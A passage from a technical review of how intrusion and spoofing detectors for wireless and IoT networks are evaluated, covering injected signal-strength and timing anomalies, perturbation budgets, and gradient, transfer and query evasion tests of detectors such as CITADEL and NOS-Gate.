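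With α = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, for example, β is 0.18. On average, 81% (0.9²) of the power in Bob's new channel then carries over from his old one, compared with only 3% (0.18²) of the power in Mallory's channel. The gap narrows if Mallory is close to Bob, because ρ is then near 1, or if Bob moves a long way between packets, because α falls and his new channel no longer resembles the old one.

Because Guo and colleagues used a mathematical model, they could derive the best possible detector, one that gives the highest recall for any chosen false-positive rate, and use it as a benchmark. That detector requires channel statistics that are rarely available in a real network. In simulation, their small neural network came close to its performance without those statistics. On a testbed they built from three inexpensive Wi-Fi boards, the neural network outperformed the older methods they compared it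 with.

They criticize some earlier tests for assuming that legitimate and rogue devices stay in separate areas. A classifier trained on such data only has to learn to tell the areas apart, and moving devices can easily cross paths. Mir's scenarios avoid this problem because both transmitters draw from the same set of locations.

An attacker is also unlikely to stop after one packet. Guo, Zhang and Hong (2026) write in *Channel Prediction-Based Physical Layer Authentication under Consecutive Spoofing Attacks* that most methods assume a single forged packet and become ineffective against a long run of them. The legitimate device keeps moving while the attacker transmits, so the last genuine measurement goes out of date. They train a neural network to predict what the genuine CSI would have been during the attack. The system adds the measured CSI to its history if it accepts a packet, and the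 predicted CSI if it rejects it. In simulations, this gave much higher accuracy than a conventional method, even during long attacks. The risk is that if the system wrongly accepts a forged packet, the attacker's signal becomes part of the reference for the next decision.

### A switch to an impostor's readings

An impostor might also be detectable from the readings it reports. Birhan (2026), in *SIDE*, tested this in 2022 with two temperature sensors of the same model. Birhan trained a neural network on 20,000 readings, taken one second apart, to predict a genuine sensor's next reading from the preceding ones. The detector flagged a stretch of readings if their average prediction error was more than six standard deviations above the mean error for genuine data.

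To simulate a takeover, Birhan joined 500 readings from the genuine sensor to 500 from the impostor. The prediction error jumped at the switch, and the detector flagged it there. On the longer test recordings, the full-size network was 99.98% accurate and the most compressed version was 98.2% accurate.

The genuine sensor, however, was indoors and averaged 36.9 °C in the test, while the impostor was outdoors in a hotter place and averaged 47.8 °C. The experiment changed the device and its surroundings together, and Birhan says the results show only that the detector can pick up a large, controlled shift in the data. They don't show that it can tell one device from another.

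Birhan's summary statistics suggest that a much simpler detector than a neural network would have done nearly as well. The lowest impostor reading was 43.5 °C, so a rule that flagged anything above 43 °C would have caught every impostor reading. That limit is about six standard deviations above the genuine sensor's mean, so fewer than 3% of genuine readings can lie above it, whatever the shape of their distribution. The rule would be just as useless as the neural network against an impostor in the same room. It would also flag the genuine sensor if somebody moved it outdoors or if a fault pushed its readings above the limit.

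Birhan chose the limit of six standard deviations after looking at the errors on the test data, which makes the accuracy figures optimistic. The surviving records also don't show whether those figures cover both sensors or only the impostor. The obvious next test is to put both sensors in the same place. Birhan lists this as future work, along with testing an impostor that imitates the genuine readings. Swapping the two sensors would also help, because if the alarm followed the outdoor location instead of the device, the detector would be responding to the weather.

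### Forged addresses on a testbed

Korkmaz and colleagues staged their attacks with real network traffic rather than signal strength or sensor readings. They attacked a Raspberry Pi in eight ways, five of which involved a forged address. One of the five exploited the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), which devices on a local network use to find the hardware address that belongs to an IP address. In this attack, called ARP spoofing, the attacking computer sent ARP requests that appeared to come from the Raspberry Pi. The other four were reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends requests with a forged sender address so that other machines send their replies to a victim. The remaining three attack types, two floods and a stream of oversized pings, targeted the Raspberry Pi directly.

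Korkmaz and colleagues ran every attack at 1, 10 and 100 packets per second, and the detector caught all 24 combinations of attack and rate. ARP spoofing had the lowest recall, at 13 of 15 time windows, compared with 102 of 103 for the other seven types together. They attribute the lower recall to the way the detector handles rare kinds of traffic. A normal minute may include only a handful of ARP packets, so a limit based only on normal traffic would be extremely low. They therefore set a minimum limit, which slightly delays detection at the start of an attack.

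Even the slowest attack sent one packet per second, or 60 per minute, which is well above a handful. The detector responds to the extra traffic from the forgery and can't check who sent it. It could therefore miss an impersonator that sends about as much traffic as the real device, which is the case a signal-strength detector is meant to catch. Korkmaz and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adjusts to the detector's limits.

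The automatic response has two problems when a device is impersonated. First, the alarm requires three abnormal windows in a row, so a two-minute attack could end before the system disconnects anything. Second, the attacks in these tests came from another computer, so disconnecting the monitored Raspberry Pi would cut off the victim and leave the impersonator on the network.

### Making the detector less predictable

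The simulated attackers in these tests don't learn from the detector's responses, but earlier work on RSSI considered attackers who do. In *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Influence*, a dissertation supervised by Natalija Vlajic, Madani (2021) argues that an attacker may be able to adapt to any detector whose limits stay fixed, and proposes varying the limits at random.

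The detector learns the usual range of RSSI readings from a device, then sets several nested acceptance ranges around the mean. For each decision, it picks one at random. A narrow range, like a low threshold, rejects more impostors but also more genuine frames. The operator can adjust how often the detector picks each range.

Suppose a device's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 dB, and the detector picks equally often between accepting readings within 3 dB of the mean and accepting those within 6 dB. A forged frame 5 dB from the mean would get through half the time, so an attacker could infer little from one success about the next attempt. But the narrow range would reject 32% of genuine frames and the wide one 5%, for an average false-positive rate of about 18%.

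Madani tested the idea in a network simulator with two legitimate devices, one attacker and ten acceptance ranges. The simulated attacker could reach almost exactly its target success rate against the baseline, an existing statistical test with fixed limits. Against the randomized version, it needed more attempts, and its success rate varied widely and fell further below the target as the target rose.

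Although the settings in this experiment favoured the wider ranges, the false-positive rate was still about 10%. That is roughly three times the rate of Mir's best classifier, but the two tests are too different for a close comparison. Madani also designed the attacker's strategy, and a different one might work better against the randomness. The simulation used a standard formula for signal loss in an office and no real radios.

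## How are changes in signal strength and latency added to recorded data?

Mixing two recordings simulates an impostor with its own transmitter. For many other attacks, testers inject an anomaly into a single recording. They choose where it starts, how long it lasts and how large it is, and they list the altered readings to compare with the detector's alarms.

Suppose a recording contains 300 signal-strength readings and the tester lowers readings 101 to 120 by 15 dB. If the detector flags readings 106 to 125, it catches 15 of the 20 altered readings (a recall of 75%) and wrongly flags 5 of the other 280 (a false-positive rate of 1.8%). A tester who checks only whether the detector flagged any part of the recording would count the same output as a complete success. Published scores use both ways of counting, so they aren't always comparable.

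The method also assumes that the original recording is free of faults. If it contains an unnoticed fault and a detector finds it, the detection is counted as a false alarm.

### Four shapes of signal loss

Cerar and colleagues used a method that several later studies copied. They started with the Rutgers recordings, in which 29 Wi-Fi nodes sent packets to one another at five levels of artificial noise. They kept only the recordings with no missing packets, 2,123 of 4,060. From these they made four datasets, one for each of four kinds of signal loss, by adding that loss to a third of the recordings (about 700) and leaving the rest unchanged. The examples below are invented and show ten readings each, while the real recordings have 300.

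| Kind of loss | Where it starts | How long it lasts | Example (dBm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −70, −71, −70, −69, −70, −71, −70, −70, −69, −70 |
| Sudden | Reading 200 to 280 | To the end | −70, −71, −70, −69, −95, −95, −95, −95, −95, −95 |
| Sudden, with recovery | Reading 25 to 275 | 5 to 20 readings | −70, −71, −70, −95, −95, −95, −70, −70, −69, −70 |
| Instantaneous | Anywhere, at about 1% of readings | 1 reading | −70, −71, −70, −69, −95, −71, −70, −70, −69, −70 |
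| Slow | Reading 1 to 20 | 150 to 180 readings | −70, −72, −72, −72, −74, −76, −76, −77, −77, −79 |

Bertalanič, Mohorčič and Fortuna explain in *GNN for Wireless Link Anomaly Detection* that the signal drops to a minimal value in the first three kinds of loss. In the slow example, the amount subtracted grows by one decibel at each reading. Ordinary variation hides the start of the decline, so the second, third and fourth readings are all −72.

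It isn't clear how steep the slow losses actually were. The printed formula multiplies the number of readings since the start by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. If the result is in decibels, the signal falls by at least 75 dB over 150 readings, far below anything a Wi-Fi receiver could pick up. The actual falls were probably only a few decibels. Cerar and colleagues tried a simple rule that flags any link whose readings have a standard deviation above 1.25 dB, and it caught just 3% of the slow losses. A steady fall of much more than 4 dB would have triggered it. The maximum length of a slow loss is also unclear, as it is given as 180 readings in one place and 280 in another.

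### What the scores measure

The one-class SVM was the best of the three anomaly detectors. Its F1 scores were 0.99 for sudden loss, 0.95 for sudden loss with recovery, 0.93 for instantaneous loss and 0.95 for slow loss.

Each of these scores is the best from four forms of input: the raw readings, seven summary statistics, a histogram and a frequency spectrum. All except the 0.95 for sudden loss with recovery also used an autoencoder, which first compressed the input to four numbers. The autoencoder mattered most for slow loss, where the one-class SVM scored between 0.56 and 0.71 without it, depending on the input. A program that flagged every link would have scored about 0.50, since a third of the links were altered.

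Cerar and colleagues trained more than 40,000 models and kept the best F1 score for each combination of technique and input. Choosing settings this way requires labels, which nobody has for a new network.

A simple rule did about as well on two of the four shapes. It flags a link if the mean and median of its readings differ by more than 3 dB, or if their standard deviation exceeds 1.25 dB. Its F1 was 0.98 for sudden loss and 0.97 for sudden loss with recovery, slightly better than the one-class SVM on the latter. Its F1 was lower for instantaneous loss, at 0.78, and only 0.06 for slow loss. The main reason to use a learned detector is therefore to catch slow losses, which most resemble a stealth attack.

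Supervised classifiers did better still, but one of the decision trees did so by relying on when the simulated losses occurred. The tree checks whether reading 290 is below −92.5 dBm, and that single check misclassified only 7 of the 2,123 links in the sudden-loss dataset. Every sudden loss started by reading 280 and lasted to the end, so reading 290 always fell inside it. The tree would miss a loss that ended at reading 289, and an attacker has no reason to follow the simulated timing.

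The timetable also caused false alarms on real data. Cerar and colleagues applied four of their models, one per shape, to 11 recordings from their own outdoor network, which uses a low-power radio standard instead of Wi-Fi. The models raised 12 alarms, of which at most three were correct. Two flagged genuine sudden losses, and one of the six slow-loss alarms came from a link that did decline slightly. Several of the false alarms came from links whose readings happened to be lower near the end, the part of the recording that the slow-loss model had learned to rely on.

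The original scores may also be too high because Cerar and colleagues treated recordings of the same link as unrelated. The dataset includes up to five recordings of each link, one per noise level, so a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. That makes the test easier than one that uses only links absent from the training set.

### A symptom without a culprit

Cerar and colleagues based all four shapes on faults they had seen on their network. The sudden loss is based on the link whose signal fell from about −70 to −90 dBm when a transceiver chip failed. The loss with recovery is based on a node that someone had accidentally downgraded to buggy firmware. They found nothing wrong with the nodes behind the instantaneous losses and suspected weather or passing trucks. Their best guess for the slow decline was ageing electronics.

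A detector that catches these shapes has detected a symptom that can have several causes. For a temporary loss, Cerar and colleagues list possible causes including a software bug, an obstacle and a jammer on a passing military vehicle. All three could produce the same 20 low readings, so nobody could identify the cause from the readings alone. That's fine for a maintenance team, which has to inspect the link anyway, but an F1 score of 0.95 on these shapes doesn't mean the detector finds 95% of attackers.

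The shapes also leave out changes that an attacker might cause. Cerar and colleagues excluded sudden increases in signal strength because a stronger signal usually makes a link more reliable, but an impostor closer to the receiver than the real device could cause such an increase. At ten readings per second, a slow loss takes 15 to 18 seconds, while electronics age over months or years, and a patient attacker could also take much longer.

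A live test avoids some of these problems. *RADIUS* (2017) describes a detector that ran on 12 sensor nodes in university offices for about 24 hours, after five minutes of training. It adjusted its threshold as the surroundings changed the signal. A day of real readings is a better test of false alarms than a 30-second recording, but the tester has much less control over which anomalies occur and when.

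### Finding the altered readings

Later studies by members of the same group kept the four shapes and changed the detector. *Resource-aware Time Series Imaging Classification for Wireless Link Layer Anomalies* combined the four datasets into one with 8,492 recordings, 2,800 altered and 5,692 unaltered. The total is misleading because each of the 2,123 original recordings appears four times, once per shape. With a random 80:20 split that ignores this, about 99% of the test recordings would have another version in the training set.

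Two studies then turned each recording into a graph, with one point per reading and links based on how often the signal moves from one level to another. In *GNN for Wireless Link Anomaly Detection*, Bertalanič and colleagues used such graphs to identify which of the four shapes a recording contained. Their average F1 was 0.956, compared with 0.906 for an earlier deep-learning classifier with about 12 times as many parameters.

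The second study, *Graph Neural Networks Based Anomalous RSSI Detection* (Bertalanič, Vnučec and Fortuna, 2025), labels each of the 300 readings separately. It can therefore show when a change began and how long it lasted, which an operator could compare with a maintenance log or a list of visitors. The F1 score was 0.94 for altered readings and 0.98 for unaltered ones. The best image-based model from the earlier study scored 0.99 and 0.97, but on the easier task of deciding whether a whole recording contained an anomaly. The graph network has about 35,000 parameters and the image-based models about 6 million, a 171-fold difference that matters on a small gateway.

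Counting each altered reading separately gives long anomalies most of the weight. On average, a slow loss alters about 165 readings, a sudden loss 60, a loss with recovery 12 or 13, and an instantaneous loss 3. With 700 recordings of each kind, slow losses account for roughly 69% of all altered readings and instantaneous losses for about 1%. Missing every instantaneous loss would lower a detector's recall by only about one percentage point. The score of 0.94 therefore depends mostly on how well the detector finds slow losses.

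### Changing more than signal strength

Testers can alter detailed channel measurements in the same way. *Sec5GLoc* (Alla and Loscri, 2025) did this to a system that locates a 5G device indoors. It used public recordings from a warehouse of about 1,200 square metres, where eight anchors (receivers at known positions) picked up the device's signal. Each anchor recorded how much of the signal arrived at each moment, including echoes from walls and shelves. A neural network estimated the device's position from all eight recordings, using a component called attention to set how much weight each anchor received.

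Alla and Loscri imitated spoofing by adding a false early arrival to the record of the anchor with the most weight, as though the device were five metres closer to it. They left the other seven records unchanged. In separate tests, they added random noise to the same anchor or removed it.

| Test | Mean error | 75th percentile of error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.58 m | 0.75 m |
| False early arrival | 0.81 m | – |
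| Weaker noise | – | 1.14 m |
| Stronger noise | – | 1.27 m |
| Anchor removed | 0.93 m | – |

The false arrival moved the estimate by far less than five metres. In some cases the network cut the anchor's weight from about 0.3 to 0.1. A version without attention did worse, and its mean error rose by about 1.38 metres. Removing the anchor did more harm than falsifying it, presumably because the altered record still contained the genuine signal. Alla and Loscri describe the effect of noise as minimal unless the noise is extreme, but even the weaker noise raised the 75th percentile by half.

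None of this tests intrusion detection, because the system outputs a position and the results are errors in metres, with no alarms, recall or false-positive rate. A system could locate a device well during an attack without alerting anyone to it. Alla and Loscri suggest that operators could watch for an anchor whose weight drops, but they don't measure how often that would catch a spoofed signal or how often the weight drops for harmless reasons. They also warn that an attacker who altered several anchors consistently might do much more damage. The single-anchor test is also somewhat artificial, since in a real attack other anchors would probably pick up the false transmission too.

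*CITADEL* (2026) tests a detector that looks for jamming in CSI. In a supplementary experiment, the simulated attacker controlled the gateway and could rewrite the CSI passing through it. Random changes evaded detection at most 13.5% of the time, while replayed measurements did so 93.7% of the time. Unlike random numbers, a replayed measurement looks like a radio channel because it was genuine when recorded, so a detector that judges each measurement by itself has little evidence that anything is wrong. *CITADEL* recommends attaching a one-time number to each set of measurements so that the receiver can reject old ones, which is a check on the messages and doesn't involve machine learning.

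The two results also show how much a test's outcome depends on which change the tester makes. A tester who tried only random noise would have concluded that the detector was hard to fool.

### What a delay changes

Delays are harder to inject than signal losses because a single late packet can affect several measurements. The most direct of these measurements is round-trip time. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) defines it, for an industrial network, as the time between a control computer's request for a reading and the arrival of the field device's answer. The study measured round-trip times with its security monitoring off and then on, because monitoring can slow a network.

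Other detectors use the gaps between packets or the duration of a flow, which the same delay affects differently. Suppose a gateway sends a sensor four requests, 100 milliseconds apart, and each answer normally arrives 20 milliseconds after its request.

| Delay added to the answers | Round-trip times (ms) | Gaps between answers (ms) | First request to last answer (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100, 100, 100 | 320 |
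| 30 ms on every answer | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 100, 100, 100 | 350 |
| 30 ms on the second answer only | 20, 50, 20, 20 | 130, 70, 100 | 320 |
| 0, 10, 20 and 30 ms in turn | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 110, 110, 110 | 350 |

A constant delay more than doubles the round-trip time but leaves the gaps unchanged. If the delay began partway through a recording, only one gap would be longer. A single late answer changes two gaps but not the duration. A tester who edits only one of these columns creates traffic that could not exist, and a detector might flag it for that reason alone.

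Attacks can also cause delays as a side effect. *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems* (2022) describes an attacker who intercepts and changes messages between two devices in a building. Passing messages through the attacker's machine changes their timing, so the proposed detector classifies the pattern of gaps between messages, for example over 20 minutes, rather than their contents.

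Ordinary congestion changes all the same measurements. When too many packets need the same link, they wait in a queue, so round trips get longer and the gaps between packets become irregular. *Anomaly Detection Within Mission-Critical Call Processing* (2024) describes more than 20 hours of measurements taken before any stress test to find the normal range of round-trip times. Even these contained spikes, some of which may have come from congestion, since other traffic shared the network.

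*A-THENA* adds timing changes to its training data as examples of harmless variation. It shifts packets in time to imitate congestion, and multiplies the timing of a flow by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 to imitate slower and faster networks. A 100-millisecond gap can become anything from 50 to 150 milliseconds and keep its original label. Another tester could add the same 50 milliseconds to that gap and label the result an attack. Training on these variations should reduce false alarms on a busy network, but it also teaches the detector to ignore an attacker whose timing changes stay within the same range.

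### Tests that alter timing

Few published studies add delay to recorded IoT traffic and score a detector on finding it, but several do something similar. *IPAL* (2021) reproduced an older detector for industrial networks that learns the usual time between packets of the same type. Only the attack-free part of the original data was public, so the *IPAL* team injected extra packets according to the published description, which split normal gaps into two shorter ones. The detection rates closely matched the original ones, and the team attributes the small differences to how each study generated its attacks.

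*Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures* (2026) simulates faulty clocks rather than slow traffic. The faults include gradual drift, fixed offsets between clocks, and accumulating irregularities. They produce false timestamps, which make packets that arrived on time look late. The study's own model detected problems faster than all seven competing models, which took between 3.1 and 5.2 time steps on average.

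According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, an earlier test that changed only the timing of attack packets had an average evasion rate of 99.99% against three detectors. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports evasion on Bot-IoT, a public dataset of simulated IoT attacks, with flow duration changed by at most 1.17 seconds for most models.

Some of these changes exist only in the detector's input table. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that altered gaps between packets became less effective after the traffic was saved to a capture file and read back in. Testing the detector only on the edited table may therefore overestimate the attack's effectiveness.

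*NOS-Gate* (Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed, 2026), the most thorough timing study, generates all its traffic instead of altering a recording. It simulates seven home networks of 32 devices for four hours each. The detector sits on the gateway, can't read the traffic's encrypted contents, and scores each flow four times a second.

Bilal and colleagues placed three limits on the attacker. First, it must send a minimum amount of data, because an attacker that does nothing would avoid detection but cause no harm. Second, its packet gaps must stay close to those of a normal device of the same type. The difference is the average distance the gaps would have to move to match. For example, if the normal gaps are 100 and 100 milliseconds and the attacker's are 80 and 140, the distances are 20 and 40, and the average is 30. Third, the attack may add only a limited average delay to other traffic in the same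 queue. Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet on a busy network, and the simulator reports these as infeasible instead of relaxing a limit.

All the detectors set their thresholds from the first 2.4 hours, which Bilal and colleagues assumed to be free of attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the results on 21 incidents were:

| Detector | What it considers | Incidents missed | Recall |
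|---|---|---|---|
| NOS-Gate | Evidence that builds up and slowly fades | 1 | 0.952 |
| TinyGRU, a small predictive neural network | The last 8 windows (2 seconds) | 3 | 0.857 |
| KitNET, a group of small autoencoders | One window at a time | 5 | 0.762 |
| Single autoencoder | One window at a time | 5 | 0.762 |

The ranking makes sense because the attacker can spread its activity out so that no single quarter-second looks unusual, but a detector with memory can still add up the small deviations. However, first-place NOS-Gate led second-place TinyGRU by only two of 21 incidents. NOS-Gate caught three that TinyGRU missed, and TinyGRU caught one that NOS-Gate missed. Bilal and colleagues call the sample modest.

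Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, scoring 64 flows four times a second produces about 15 false alarms a minute across the network, or about one every four minutes on a single flow. If one alarm is enough to count an incident as caught, a false alarm during a long incident could be counted as a detection. The gateway acts only after three alarms within two seconds.

When the gateway acts on a flow, it lowers the flow's priority instead of blocking it. With NOS-Gate as the detector, this shortened the 99.9th-percentile queueing delay by about 3.2 milliseconds on average. It lengthened the delay by 0.3 milliseconds with KitNET and by 0.9 milliseconds with the single autoencoder. A detector that slows down the wrong flows can therefore cause some of the latency it is meant to detect.

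NOS-Gate keeps a separate memory for each flow, so an attacker could use many short flows to keep evidence from building up in any one of them. Bilal and colleagues mention this weakness but don't test it.

### How large a change is safe?

*EcoDefender* (Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Abdul Wahab, 2025) proposes a robustness guarantee for a detector that combines an autoencoder with an isolation forest and runs on Raspberry Pi gateways. The detector had an F1 score of 0.92 on unaltered Bot-IoT traffic.

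Jamshidi and colleagues also name two timing changes that a robustness test should include. Packet-rate smoothing makes the sending rate more even, and duration padding makes a flow last longer. If 1,000 packets take 20 seconds instead of 10, the average rate drops from 100 to 50 per second. Packet count, duration and rate are three of the detector's eight inputs, so a realistic test has to change duration and rate together. The researchers say they measure robustness by the resulting fall in F1 and AUC, but they publish no scores for either change, so *EcoDefender* gives no evidence about how well the detector withstands altered timing.

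The guarantee depends on how quickly the score can change. Suppose that changing the inputs by some amount can never change the score by more than L times that amount. L is a sensitivity constant, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. An attack whose score is above the threshold by a margin m will then stay above it as long as

L × ε < m,

where ε is the perturbation budget.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.50, an attack scores 0.70 and the constant L is 2. The margin is 0.20, so the guarantee covers any change smaller than 0.20 / 2 = 0.10. A change of 0.08 can lower the score by at most 0.16, to 0.54, which still triggers the alarm. The guarantee does not cover a change of 0.15, which could lower the score by as much as 0.30, to 0.40. The actual drop may be smaller, since L describes the worst case.

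The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many attacks such a rule might cover. On a scale where low values are suspicious, attacks averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and they overlapped with harmless traffic around 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of attacks score at least 0.20 below the threshold. With a constant of 2, the other quarter would have no guarantee against a change of 0.10. The 2 is only an illustration, because Jamshidi and colleagues don't report their detector's constant. The 0.10 refers to the rescaled inputs, so it doesn't translate directly into seconds or packets.

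A more basic problem is that the constant L may not exist. An isolation forest splits its inputs at fixed points. If a tree splits at 10 seconds, flows that last 9.999 and 10.001 seconds go down different branches and can get different scores. With 100 trees each jump is small, but it happens over an arbitrarily small change in the input, so no finite L can bound it. The formula also treats the balance between the autoencoder and the forest as fixed, but a small neural network recalculates it for every flow. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold for *EcoDefender* as described, though the rule would work for a detector with a smooth score and a known constant, such as a suitably designed autoencoder on its own.

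## How small a change can a detector still catch?

The smallest change a detector can catch depends on how much the measurement normally varies and how many readings the detector combines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that latency on a link averages 40 milliseconds (ms) with a standard deviation of 5 ms, and that the delays are independent and follow a bell curve. If the detector raises an alarm when a packet takes longer than 55 ms, which is three standard deviations above the average, about one harmless packet in 740 triggers a false alarm.

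The detector catches 97.7% of delayed packets when an attack adds 25 ms to every packet, because this raises the average to 65 ms, two standard deviations above the threshold. If the attack adds only 5 ms, the average is 45 ms, two standard deviations below the threshold, and the detector catches 2.3%.

The detector can find the smaller shift by averaging 25 packets at a time. Random variations partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the average is 1 ms (5 divided by the square root of 25). The threshold can then drop to 43 ms without causing more false alarms.

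| What the detector checks | Alarm above | False-positive rate | Recall, 25 ms added | Recall, 5 ms added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One packet | 55 ms | 0.13% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Average of 25 packets | 43 ms | 0.13% | Almost 100% | 97.7% |

Averaging takes time, however, and catching a shift half as large would take four times as many packets. Averaging also dilutes a short attack. If only 5 of the 25 packets are 5 ms late, the average rises by 1 ms, and recall drops back to 2.3%.

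Real delays are neither normally distributed nor independent. A few messages often take much longer than the rest, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Gkoulis (2026), in *Making the Telemetry Pipeline Measurable*, notes that these long delays can directly affect alerts and automated control. *Stochastic End-to-End Latency Modeling of the IoT-Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) models Internet round-trip times with a skewed curve, the Weibull distribution. With its parameters, 0.67% of harmless round trips would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, causing about five times as many false alarms as in the textbook example.

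Delays also tend to come in runs, because a queue that holds up one packet usually holds up the next. Inoie and Inoue (2025) prove in *Effects of the Auto-Correlation of Delays on the Age of Information* that strong dependence between successive delays makes the data in a monitoring system less up to date. This dependence also makes averaging less effective. Suppose neighbouring delays in the textbook example have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further packet. The standard deviation of the 25-packet average is then about 1.7 ms. The false-positive rate rises from 0.13% to nearly 4%, and recall for the 5 ms shift falls to 88%.

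### What a perturbation budget limits

A perturbation budget ε is hard to interpret without its unit. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, or 1%, 5% and 10% of each input's range. If the longest flow in a dataset lasts 1,000 seconds and a typical one lasts 2 seconds, even the 1% budget allows a change of 10 seconds, five times the length of a typical flow.

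*Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) tests detectors for the networks inside vehicles, using budgets of 1 and 5 for the most that any byte of a message may change. A byte ranges from 0 to 255, so a budget of 5 is about 2% of the range and stricter than a budget of 0.05 in the other study. According to the vehicle study, even a small numerical change may alter what a message means. Adding 1 to a temperature is probably harmless, but adding 1 to a command code might produce a different command.

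Some inputs depend on others, as a flow's packet rate depends on its duration. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) applies its limit of ε first and then recalculates the dependent inputs, some of which can then change by more than ε. A guarantee such as *EcoDefender*'s margin rule would also have to cover the recalculated values.

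### Gradient tests

The gradient of a detector's score describes how quickly the score changes when each input changes slightly. Testers use it to look for changes that lower the score as much as possible within a budget, which limits the size of the change. The simplest such test, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) refines the change over many steps and usually lowers the score further. Both tests show how many attacks a detector still catches at a given budget. The Carlini–Wagner test instead looks for the smallest change that reverses the detector's decision, which gives an estimate of the budget an attacker needs.

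None of these searches is certain to find the worst case. If a detector still catches 95% of attacks altered with FGSM, a better search might reduce that to 50%. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that many proposed defences failed against stronger tests. A low evasion rate can therefore mean either that the detector is robust or that the test was weak.

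Calculating the exact gradient requires full knowledge of the detector, so this is a white-box test. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, considers black-box attacks the most practical because they require little or no knowledge of the system.

Testers usually simulate an attacker without full knowledge of the detector in one of two ways. In a transfer test, they build a substitute detector, find changes that fool it, and try those changes on the real one. In a query test, they submit inputs to the real detector and use its answers to guide the search. Transfer tests are also useful for detectors without a usable gradient, as in the vehicle study, which calculated its changes on a neural network and then tried them on simpler models.

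### A jamming detector under five tests

The evaluation of *CITADEL* used both approaches. Its detector looks for jamming in two stages. The first, a very small neural network on each sensor's microcontroller, examines a window of 32 consecutive CSI measurements (about eight seconds) and passes on anything suspicious. The second runs on a more powerful computer and combines a classifier with a check for unfamiliar signals. On unaltered recordings, the two stages together caught all the known types of jamming and flagged 97.1% of windows with new types as anomalous, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

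The largest change allowed was ε = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation of the training data. This meant at most 1 dB in magnitude and 10 degrees in phase on each subcarrier. The changes also had to vary smoothly over time and between neighbouring subcarriers, as they would in a real radio channel. *CITADEL* justifies the limit by arguing that larger changes would exceed the channel's observed variability. That is an odd reason for a limit of a tenth of a standard deviation, but the training data included jamming, so a quiet channel may vary much less.

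| Test at ε = 0.10 | Access to the detector | Attack windows that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient test of the first stage | Full | Under 0.7% |
| Gradient test of the second stage | Full | 0.57% in the worst case |
| Changes transferred from substitute models | None | Up to 1.95% |
| Repeated queries | Its answers | Up to 11.7% |
| Trained generators of altered CSI | None | Up to 57.9% |

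The figure of under 0.7% therefore applies only to the gradient test. That test assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, so it should find at least as many evasions as the query test, which assumes no knowledge. It found fewer, so it evidently missed the worst case. *CITADEL* attributes this to a conflict between the two stages. A change that lowers one stage's score barely affects the other's, which makes it hard for a gradient search to defeat both at once, but the query test didn't depend on those gradients.

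Two details make the query result less alarming. The 11.7% was for a type of jamming that the detector already missed in about 5% of unaltered windows. The successful query test also used the detector's numerical scores, while another that used only its yes-or-no decisions never succeeded. A detector that reports alarms without revealing its scores would give an attacker less information.

The 57.9% result is harder to dismiss. It was for sweeping jamming, which moves across frequencies, and the first stage missed most of those windows. The second stage never received them, so its ability to catch nearly everything that reaches it doesn't justify *CITADEL*'s description of this as a computational shortcut and not a security breach. A change large enough to hide the jamming might also make it too weak to disrupt the link, but the researchers couldn't check this because they altered the recorded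 CSI digitally and didn't transmit the altered signals.

The size of the change mattered a lot in this test. At half the budget, the same generator hid 16.3% of the sweeping jamming and 4.2% on average across four types. Some competing detectors did far worse. JamShield, for example, caught 99.1% of known jamming in the unaltered recordings but missed 92.3% of the altered windows at the smaller budget.

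### Wi-Fi data altered after reception

In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) examined the effect of physical limits as a main question. They tested neural networks that use Wi-Fi signals to recognize people or their activities. These networks use the same CSI measurements as some detectors that look for impersonators, though they aren't intrusion detectors themselves.

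Gopalakrishnan and Hailes changed the data after the receiver had extracted the channel state information (CSI) and before the data reached the neural network. An attacker with only a radio couldn't do this. They chose this point because the receiver's hardware is too complicated for a gradient search, and because direct access to the data should give an upper bound on the harm. The result is only an estimate of that bound, since the search may miss the most harmful change.

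The budget is the ratio of the signal's energy to the change's energy, in decibels. At 40 dB, the change has 1% of the signal's amplitude, and at 5 dB it has 56%. The table shows how often the change made a network report the wrong activity, averaged over five types of network.

| Budget | Size of change relative to signal | Laboratory data, full knowledge | Laboratory data, transfer | Homes and offices, full knowledge | Homes and offices, transfer |
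|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 1% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 34.5% | 2.1% | 47.7% | 3.6% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 58.9% | 7.7% | 59.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 dB | 56% | 64.8% | 14.5% | 69.4% | 22.1% |

A 10% change fooled the networks in a third to a half of cases when the tester knew everything about them (a white-box test), but in under 4% of cases when the tester had worked out the change on a different network. White-box success rates also varied widely between networks. On the laboratory data, averaged over all sizes of change, they were 4.2% against the simplest network and 60.6% against the most vulnerable one.

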